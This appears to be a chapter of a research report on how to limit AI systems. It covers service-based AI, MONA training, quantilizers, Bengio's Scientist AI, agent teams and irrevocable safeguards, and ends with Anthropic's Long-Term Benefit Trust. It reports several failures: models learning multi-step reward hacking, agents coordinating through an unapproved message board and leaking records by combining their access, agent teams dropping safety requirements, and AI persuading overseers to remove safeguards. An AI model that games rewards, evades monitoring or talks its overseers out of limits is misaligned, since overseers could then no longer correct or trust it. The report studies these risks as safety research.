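The less a system can do, the less auditors have to check. Some limits sit outside the system, such as Shu and Wei's three boundaries, which leave irreversible decisions to humans. Other researchers would build limits into a system's purpose, its training rewards or the way it chooses actions. These designs have to work even if competitors do better with fewer limits, and even if many limited systems together can do things that none of them could do alone.

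### Separate services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) expected superintelligence to take the form of many services that each perform a particular kind of task. He questioned the assumption that it would be a single agent with its own goals. Each service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, according to Lee's (2021) summary in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*. For instance, a translation service could draw on a great deal of knowledge about the world and translate better than any person, but it would still only take in one text and return another.

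Drexler thought that even self-improvement could work this way. One tool might propose a design for a new model, a second might train it and a third might test it. None of them would need to rewrite itself. AI could then improve quickly while people decided which services to develop, and agents would be one kind of product among many. Drexler also warned that the same services could help somebody build a dangerous agent, and he called for more research on how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

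*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would allow powerful AI, but not systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow. A self-driving car is autonomous, but only on roads. A chatbot that waits for questions is general and intelligent but not very autonomous. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and thinks that people can govern them like other powerful technologies, and that the danger comes from systems that match or exceed the best humans on all three properties.

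To discourage the combination, Aguirre would make developers of systems that have it strictly liable, so that they pay for any harm even if they were careful, and would shield developers of more limited systems from this liability. He would also cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, which would limit how capable a system is and how fast it works.

However, a customer can add a property that the developer left out. A short program can turn a chatbot into an agent by prompting it for the next step towards a goal, carrying out that step, feeding back the result and repeating the process. Aguirre's limit therefore has to apply to the finished product as well as to the model inside it.

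### Rewarding one step at a time

A system with a narrow task may still learn to do it in a way its developers would reject. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method that limits how far ahead a system learns to plan.

Suppose an AI system writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits both steps with the final score, so if thorough tests lead to a score of 6 and feeble ones to 10, the system learns to write feeble tests. Under MONA, the final score does not count towards the first step. Instead, an overseer rates the tests by how useful they look for the project, perhaps 8 for thorough tests and 3 for feeble ones, so the system learns to write thorough tests.

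In symbols, ordinary training adjusts the action at step t to increase

r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the weight on the future. MONA increases only r_t + a_t, where a_t is the overseer's approval of that step. The overseer does the looking ahead, so the system gains nothing in training from a move whose only purpose is to set up a later trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on programming, loan decisions and a small simulated world. It prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary training had produced, even though the overseer could not detect it. But a system trained this way has difficulty learning good strategies whose point the overseer cannot see, which is a considerable drawback if the system is supposed to be more capable than its overseers. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. It affects only what a system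 learns, so a company would still need to restrict what the system can do once it is in use.

### Choosing from actions that people trust

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard a system searches for the best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, whose goal does not include avoiding a crash. Taylor's alternative, called a quantilizer, starts from a range of actions that people trust, such as the trades a competent human might make, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks them by expected payoff and picks at random from the top few per cent.

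Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely trades and one of them would cause a crash. Picking a trade at random would cause a crash with probability 0.001. If the dangerous trade also looks the most profitable, a system that always picks the most profitable-looking trade is certain to choose it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% chooses among ten trades, so it causes a crash with probability 0.1.

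It cannot do worse than that. If p(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted range, h(a) is its harm and q is the share that the quantilizer picks from, each action in the top share becomes 1/q times as likely as before and every other action becomes impossible. If no action has negative harm, then

expected harm = Σ_top (p(a)/q) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ_all p(a) × h(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted range. Picking from the top 1% can therefore multiply that harm by at most 100. MIRI adds that quantilization is the best strategy that limits harm in this way.

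| The system picks from | About as selective as | Highest expected harm, if the trusted range's is 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trusted actions | One human attempt | 0.001 |
| The top 10% | The best of 10 human attempts | 0.01 |
| The top 1% | The best of 100 human attempts | 0.1 |
| The top 0.1% | The best of 1,000 human attempts | 1 |

In the last row a crash could be certain, so the bound guarantees nothing. Stronger optimisation weakens the bound because it narrows the choice to fewer actions, which may include the harmful ones. This is a serious problem for systems meant to outperform people. If only one human attempt in a million would solve a problem, a quantilizer has to pick from roughly the top millionth to solve it reliably. For the bound to keep expected harm below 0.1, the expected harm of the trusted range would have to be below one in ten million.

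Long tasks increase the risk. An agent that makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 1%, could end up with 100¹⁰ times the expected harm of the trusted range. It could instead choose a whole plan at once, but then people would have to supply a trusted range of plans. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of trusted range.

The trusted range can also go out of date. MIRI points out that a system that aims only for a good enough result might build another system that optimises without limit. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this as long as such delegation is very unusual within the trusted range. That was a safe assumption in 2015, but people now commonly hand tasks to AI agents.

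*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a system in which an optimising policy takes most of the actions, and a trusted mentor takes over when the system's expected future reward falls too low. If one parameter is set high enough, the optimising policy never takes an action that fits a given simple description before a mentor has. So if "causes a catastrophe" has a simple description, and the mentors would never cause one, the system will not cause one either. This guarantee holds even for a policy that always takes the action it expects to be best. But the proof applies to an idealised agent that considers every possible program as an explanation of what it sees, which no real computer can do. The rule also seems to block useful new actions that are as simple to describe as the harmful ones.

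### A predictor with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to remove the goals altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but does not try to change it. People could use it for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely, and to check the actions of other systems. Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build an alternative to the leading companies' AI, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

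In July 2026, the project published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues), which relies on two main design choices.

The first concerns the training data. If a website says that a pill cures baldness, the data records that the website made this claim, and the predictor separately estimates whether the pill works. The predictor can then learn from what people write without learning to talk, flatter or scheme as they do.

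The second is that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose a forecaster predicts a run on a bank, and the prediction frightens customers into causing one. A forecaster who got a bonus for being right would learn that alarming forecasts earn bonuses. Bengio and colleagues train the predictor on a fixed set of data, so the effects of its answers can't influence that round of training.

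A separate guardrail program decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of harm compared with saying nothing. If the chance of harm is one in 10,000 without the answer and one in 1,000 with it, the odds rise about tenfold, and a guardrail that allows only a fivefold increase would withhold the answer.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

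P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

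Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to understate risks on many questions in a coordinated way. If a harmful plan needed 30 particular wrong answers, and each independently had a 50% chance of occurring, the chance of getting all 30 would be about one in a billion. But one shared flaw, such as a tendency to underrate a whole class of risks, could produce all 30. They argue that C is small because nothing in training favours harm. Nobody has measured C or R for a real system, although LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

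The safety case improves on the 2025 proposal, but its scope is narrow. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data, or several predictors that interact. The process that turns raw text into labelled claims exists only as a list of requirements. The case also excludes agents that people build on top of the predictor, a subject LawZero is now researching. For example, a company could ask the predictor which of 1,000 actions would probably earn the most money and have another program carry out that action. People could read that program, unlike a neural network, but the combination would be an agent, and its safety would depend heavily on the guardrail.

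*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a dilemma for the plan to use a Scientist AI to guard an untrusted agent. If the agent is more powerful than the guard, the guard cannot reliably block every harmful request. If the two are equally capable, it is unclear why anyone would use the agent at all.

### Would limited systems lose to unlimited ones?

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the classic objection to all such designs in 1993. He argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly inferior to a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machine.

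In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen gave two reasons why people would turn tools into agents. An agent saves its owner the trouble of carrying out a tool's advice. It can also become more intelligent, because it chooses what to look at, calculate or try next. Suppose a cable has a break in one of 1,024 places, and a measurement at any point shows which side the break is on. A system that chooses where to measure can halve the possibilities each time and find the break in ten measurements. A system that only analyses measurements from random points would usually need hundreds.

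Events in 2026 mostly support Vinge and Gwern. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without being asked, using any accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Kolt notes that someone once predicted society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, and that society has not rejected them.

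AI companies have delegated a lot of their own work too, including most of the code-writing at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But people were still involved in most of Google DeepMind's code changes in October, and METR did not think that AI could yet do the most important parts of Anthropic's training research on its own. Companies have delegated writing code much faster than deciding what code to write. That could be a deliberate limit, but it may just be because the models could not yet make those decisions well.

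Defenders of limits can reply that many valuable uses need little autonomy. An engineer could use a tool to work out where to measure the cable and still find the break in ten measurements. Somebody has to go to the cable anyway, so making the tool an agent would add little. Aguirre expects tools to transform medicine, speed up science and improve education.

Developers could also let a system work alone for a long time while limiting what it can affect. Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the result was a file that a small program could check. A task like that needs no bank account, email address or power to hire other agents, so developers could refuse these permissions. Refusing them is a better answer to Gwern than banning agents, because the system can still choose what to calculate and try inside its sealed environment.

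It does not fully answer Vinge, because companies compete over the remaining difference. Suppose a company would earn £8 million with a tool and £10 million with an agent, but the agent would cause an expected £3 million of harm to other people. Without liability, the company chooses the agent. Under Aguirre's strict liability, the company would have to pay for that harm, which reduces the agent's expected value to £7 million, so the company chooses the tool.

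*Distributional AGI Safety* describes a similar problem among AI agents that sell their services. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents can undercut careful ones. The paper proposes safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. This works only if customers can trust the certificates, and according to the paper, the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. Vinge was therefore right about unregulated competition, but governments can make the safer product more profitable.

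### Do limited parts make a limited whole?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any mental work that people can. *Distributional AGI Safety* argues that it might first appear in a group of agents that each lack this ability. For example, a group could write a financial report that none of its members could write alone. One agent could search for company filings, another could extract the figures, a third could analyse the trends, and a fourth could assign the work and combine the results.

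A regulator that tested each agent separately might find four harmless specialists. There might also be no clear moment at which the group became generally intelligent. The paper therefore suggests tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

Some limits add up predictably. If 1,000 agents can each spend £100, together they can spend at most £100,000, however they coordinate. The combined effect of limits on access is less predictable. For example, one agent may be able to read customers' records but not send anything outside the company, while another can send email outside the company but not read the records. If they can exchange messages, together they can leak the records.

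Developers have to limit agents' connections as well as the agents themselves. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes dividing agents into groups by the work they do, with a monitored gateway for requests between groups. It also proposes a boundary around the whole market of agents, with controls on every channel to the outside. However, any useful channel could also leak, and the people who check what passes through may be overwhelmed or manipulated.

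The paper suggests that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because people can regulate messages between agents more easily than thoughts inside a neural network. Drexler was similarly optimistic that collusion among AI systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. The July attack on Hugging Face counts against relying on this, because messages help overseers only if somebody is watching the channels, and supposedly isolated agents communicated through an unapproved message board. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent agents as having coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

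Groups can also do harm without colluding. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In each team, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmer agents each received one.

The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 each, their treatment would bring the average across all 100 patients to $1,080, before counting the cost of discharging the others. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up, and on most models teams gave up much more than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos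 Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data. When they did notice that it missed sick patients, they were more likely to treat the problem as somebody else's. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After allowing for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference was only 4 points.

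These figures show a correlation, and another AI model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. Mythos Preview's teams were only 3 points less safe than its single agents on that task, so a model that does well in one kind of team may do badly in another. All the models were Anthropic's.

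Several obvious remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but peer review did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was responsible for safety did not reliably work either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, helped more, raising the share of cases caught on the sepsis task by 26 percentage points. Combining a lead with a written statement of the safety requirements was the most reliable remedy and raised that share by 32 points.

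This result complicates efforts to make AI safe by giving each agent as little freedom as possible. The programmers kept to their own parts of the work, as limited agents should, and this was a large part of the problem. The remedy was to give one of them, the safety lead, a wider view and more power than the rest. However, a compromised or misaligned lead could do more damage than any other member of the team. Developers could reduce this danger by letting the lead change anything inside a sealed workspace while a person or a separate system controls what leaves it.

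## Should any safeguard be impossible to undo?

Someone can remove almost any safeguard, whether it's a bank's software team, a regulator or the AI's developer. For example, whoever controls what leaves a sealed workspace can also decide to open it. Nobody could remove an irrevocable safeguard, including the people who made it. Careless successors couldn't undo it and clever arguments couldn't lead anyone to undo it, but it would also stay in place if someone found out that it was a mistake.

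### What people can make permanent

People could try to make a shutdown permanent by deleting the model. They could also build a constraint into an AI system or a chip, or write a commitment into a treaty or a company's charter.

Nobody can restart a model once every copy of its weights is deleted, but the developer still has the data, code and staff to train another one much like it. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, replacing a $100 million model two years later would cost about $11 million. Deletion fails completely if somebody else has a copy. Deleting the weights also destroys evidence, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would instead require companies to preserve them after a shutdown.

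A constraint that exists only in a model's training is much easier to undo. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that anyone with the weights can cheaply reverse the usual training that makes a model refuse requests. A manufacturer could build a limit into a chip so that no software update removes it, but people could still switch to other chips. Patell and Guest discuss chips that would enforce agreed limits on the AI they run, but these may take several years to develop. They also mention the locks that stop individual officers from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation. Those locks work, but they do not restrain the military as a whole.

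Institutional commitments depend on people continuing to honour them. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon the protection of human dignity, but Germans could still adopt a new constitution. An "irrevocable" safeguard is therefore usually just very slow or difficult to undo.

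### Binding later decision-makers

The people who create a safeguard may judge it better than those who later want to remove it, because by then those people may be losing money or falling behind a rival. Anthropic, for example, dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, citing competition. Even a 5% chance each year that somebody wrongly removes a safeguard would add up to a 64% chance over 20 years. However, the safeguard also becomes less likely to suit the technology over that time.

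Rivals may also refuse to trust a promise that its maker can break. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Without that reassurance, a frightened rival might attack before the United States gained a decisive advantage.

An ordinary promise might not be enough. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government, and the sanctions and lost reputation from breaking its promise would set it back 30. It will make the promise, wait until it has the power to dominate, and then break the promise and accept the penalty. The promise holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain, and a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Spending money in advance to prove good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive government would also spend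 it to avoid an early attack. And a government that is sincere now may have different leaders or ambitions by the time it has the power.

Patell and Guest therefore consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the threatening action difficult or impossible. For example, American AI systems might lack the abilities needed for a crippling attack, or reliably refuse to use them. If rivals could be sure of this, they would have no reason to attack out of fear.

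Rivals may not need to be sure, however. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 20 in a preventive war. The rival thinks the United States has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and, if it does, a 60% chance of using it. The expected loss from waiting is 30, so the rival attacks. If partial safeguards lower the 60% to 30%, the expected loss falls to 15 and the rival does better to wait. Patell and Guest add that the reassurance might only have to last until the rival catches up. The need to reassure rivals is therefore a good argument for binding commitments, but a weaker one for permanent commitments.

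### Could a system talk its overseers round?

If an overseer can remove a safeguard, a system may be able to persuade the overseer to remove it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

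AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance. Among people who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a professional canvasser.

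AI persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, about 37 per conversation. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling when their conversation partner was making things up. This is a problem for an overseer who has to decide quickly from a long, confident report.

But Hackenburg and colleagues did not test overseers, although they name auditors as possible targets. The participants had little at stake, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. An auditor who knows that a system may try to get its limits removed would probably be harder to persuade. However, a system that works with an auditor every day has much longer than 14 minutes to persuade them.

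Two of the results suggest alternatives to an irrevocable safeguard. When the researchers limited AI to about 50 words a message and a delay of about a minute and a half, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. When they contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Overseers could therefore accept only short written requests to remove a safeguard, and wait several months before deciding. They could still be persuaded under these rules, because a system limited to human speed would argue as well as an elite debater and could repeat its case throughout the wait.

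### The value of waiting

Economists have a general argument against irreversible decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when the results of such a decision are uncertain, staying free to act differently as new information arrives has extra value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, since both give up the freedom to choose later. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, concludes from this work that an irreversible step should meet a much higher standard than a reversible one.

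Suppose a government is considering a permanent limit on AI. There is an 80% chance that the limit is right, which would bring a benefit of 10, and a 20% chance that it is wrong, which would bring a loss of 30. Committing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The government could instead impose a temporary limit for a year, at a loss of 1, and find out whether the limit is right before making it permanent. This has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Waiting is therefore better than committing now, even though committing now is better than having no limit.

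Waiting is an advantage only if the government learns something useful in that year and the temporary limit survives. If a company persuades the government to lift the limit and then publishes a dangerous model's weights, nobody can take them back. The economists' argument therefore applies against every kind of irreversible step, which can include removing a safeguard. Li also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that people should give disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when those outcomes cannot be reversed.

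### When permanence is worth its price

Whether to make a safeguard irrevocable depends on how likely people are to remove a good one and how much it would cost to be stuck with a bad one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a safeguard is a mistake. If it is sound but revocable, there is a 10% chance that somebody will wrongly remove it, which leads to a catastrophe that costs 100. Making it irrevocable then saves

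0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8.

If being stuck with a mistake would do 10 units of harm, the expected harm from making the safeguard irrevocable is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so irrevocability is worth having. If it would do 60 units, the expected harm is 12 and the safeguard should stay revocable. The two options are equally good at 40 units.

These figures are illustrative, and they assume that people can remove a mistaken revocable safeguard before it does any harm. The case for permanence is stronger if the safeguard would prevent a worse catastrophe. But a bad safeguard might itself cause a catastrophe, for example by disabling a country's defences during an attack, so being unable to remove it could also do great harm.

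Permanence is easier to justify for a narrow prohibition that people could live with even if it turned out to be unnecessary. If a permanent ban on AI launching nuclear weapons proved too cautious, people would have to keep making launch decisions themselves. A permanent limit on the abilities of all AI could do much more harm, because it might rule out new medicines or the AI that people need to defend themselves against other AI.

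Using an irreversible safeguard also harms people who depend on the system. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, and customers later regained access to them. If the government had ordered the models deleted, a laboratory that relied on one of them would have had to replace it permanently. A developer could avoid this loss by encrypting a withdrawn model's weights and splitting the key among several independent bodies, as officials could with the key to a keep-alive signal. The developer would then have to protect the encrypted copy for as long as the model remained dangerous.

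### Passing a constraint to successors

A permanent constraint on one AI system achieves little if the system can help build another without it. Patell and Guest describe a possible solution in which each system helps to build a successor only if the successor has the same constraint, including the rule about its own successors. But developers cannot yet reliably make even one system refuse what it should, and this constraint would have to survive every later round of training. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing it on intact, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. Raising that to 90% would require a chance of about 99% per generation.

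The constraint would also have to cover what the systems invent. A government could design a new weapon with AI and then use it without any AI. To prevent this, the constraint might have to rule out much research that also has peaceful uses. Rivals would have to verify that every known system had the constraint and that no secret system existed without it.

A system that successfully preserves a constraint through every generation has to resist people who want to change it, which conflicts with corrigibility, the requirement that a system accept correction. If developers specified the constraint badly, they might be unable to fix it. Patell and Guest also warn that a technique for locking in good principles could lock in malicious ones. For example, a government that could make all future systems respect other countries' borders could use the same method to make them obey its ruling party.

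People could avoid much of this danger by enforcing the constraint themselves. They could test each successor system and refuse to use any that lacked the constraint, without training any system to resist change. The people who replace them could drop this rule, so it is less permanent, but a mistake in it would be much easier to correct.

### Hard to undo, but not impossible

A safeguard can be difficult to remove without being irrevocable, for example if removal requires a supermajority. Suppose five trustees control a safeguard. If it is sound, a persuasive AI system has a 48% chance of talking each trustee into removing it, based on the share of opponents whom AI won over in the persuasion experiments. If it is a mistake, each trustee has a 90% chance of recognising this and voting to remove it. If the trustees decide independently, the results are as follows.

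| Votes needed | Chance that they remove a sound safeguard | Chance that they remove a mistaken one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 46% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 16% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 2.5% | 59% |

Requiring four votes to remove a safeguard is much safer than requiring three, and the trustees would still remove most bad ones. Requiring unanimity would leave a bad safeguard in place about two times in five. Extra votes add less protection if the same argument persuades everyone, so trustees should have different backgrounds and hear the case separately before they discuss it.

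A compulsory delay gives outsiders time to object and lets the effect of a persuasive conversation fade. Suppose a supermajority and a delay together cut the chance of wrongful removal from the earlier comparison's 10% to 3%, but a mistaken safeguard does 10 units of damage before people can remove it. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 0.03 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4. This is lower than the loss of 8 from a safeguard that people can remove easily, or 12 from an irrevocable one if being stuck with a mistaken safeguard does 60 units of damage.

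The delay could apply only to loosening a limit. If one trustee could tighten the limit immediately but loosening it took four votes and six months, the system could not use an emergency as an excuse to escape it. But an unnecessary tightening could disrupt a hospital for six months, so this rule suits systems whose users have a backup.

An expiry date forces people to review a safeguard, which is useful when knowledge changes quickly. But if the reviewers are busy or cannot agree, the safeguard lapses, so a company that wants to be rid of it only has to prolong the argument. Putting the expiry date on the permission to run the system is safer. If the reviewers don't renew the permission, the system has to stop and the safeguard stays in place, as with the chips that need a regular signal to keep working.

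The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a similar default. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest suggest that an AI agreement could similarly trigger penalties, locking or disabling important assets if a country launched a first strike. They are unsure whether anyone should be able to halt the penalties. Allowing it might let a powerful violator escape punishment, but a false alarm could be disastrous if nobody could intervene.

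Governments could also arrange to lose something valuable if they break a commitment. In another of Patell and Guest's proposals, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control. It could keep using them remotely with no time limit, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. However, an aggressive government might gain more from breaking the commitment than the chips are worth, and it might also try to take them back by force.

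### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust combines several of these ideas. It is an independent body with five seats for trustees who have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this power has no expiry date.

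The Trust's rules can still change. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls the arrangement an experiment that should be hard to undo but that the company was unlikely to get right the first time. The company expected most amendments to need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls this "a kind of failsafe" that protects shareholders against the trustees.

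The supermajority needed was to rise as the Trust gained power. This fits the economists' argument, because the freedom to change a new arrangement is most valuable while people are still learning how it works. This reasoning depends on the early lessons staying relevant, which is uncertain for a company whose technology changes so quickly.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the company's 2026 changes, raises the worry that shareholders could overrule the trustees. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no clause allowing this in the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood in early October. Converting the Trust's special share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent. Any way to override the trustees therefore had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Without it, outsiders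 could not tell how permanent the Trust was, and loops called on Anthropic to publish it.

The share sale also affects who could form a supermajority. Under the registration statement, Anthropic would issue a single share to a company of its seven founders just before the sale, and that share would carry 50.1% of the vote on most matters. If the failsafe counted votes the same way and required, say, 85%, nobody could use it without the founders, and the founders would need about 70% of the remaining votes. Unlike the Trust's power, the founders' power has a built-in end, because their share disappears if fewer than three of them are left in that company for 90 days.

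Even a permanent Trust would not make Anthropic's safety policies permanent. The Trust already existed when the company dropped its pause commitments. It chooses directors, and they can change a policy if they think the change is right. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Of the five Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026, so the trustees' collective judgement could change completely without anyone amending the Trust's rules.
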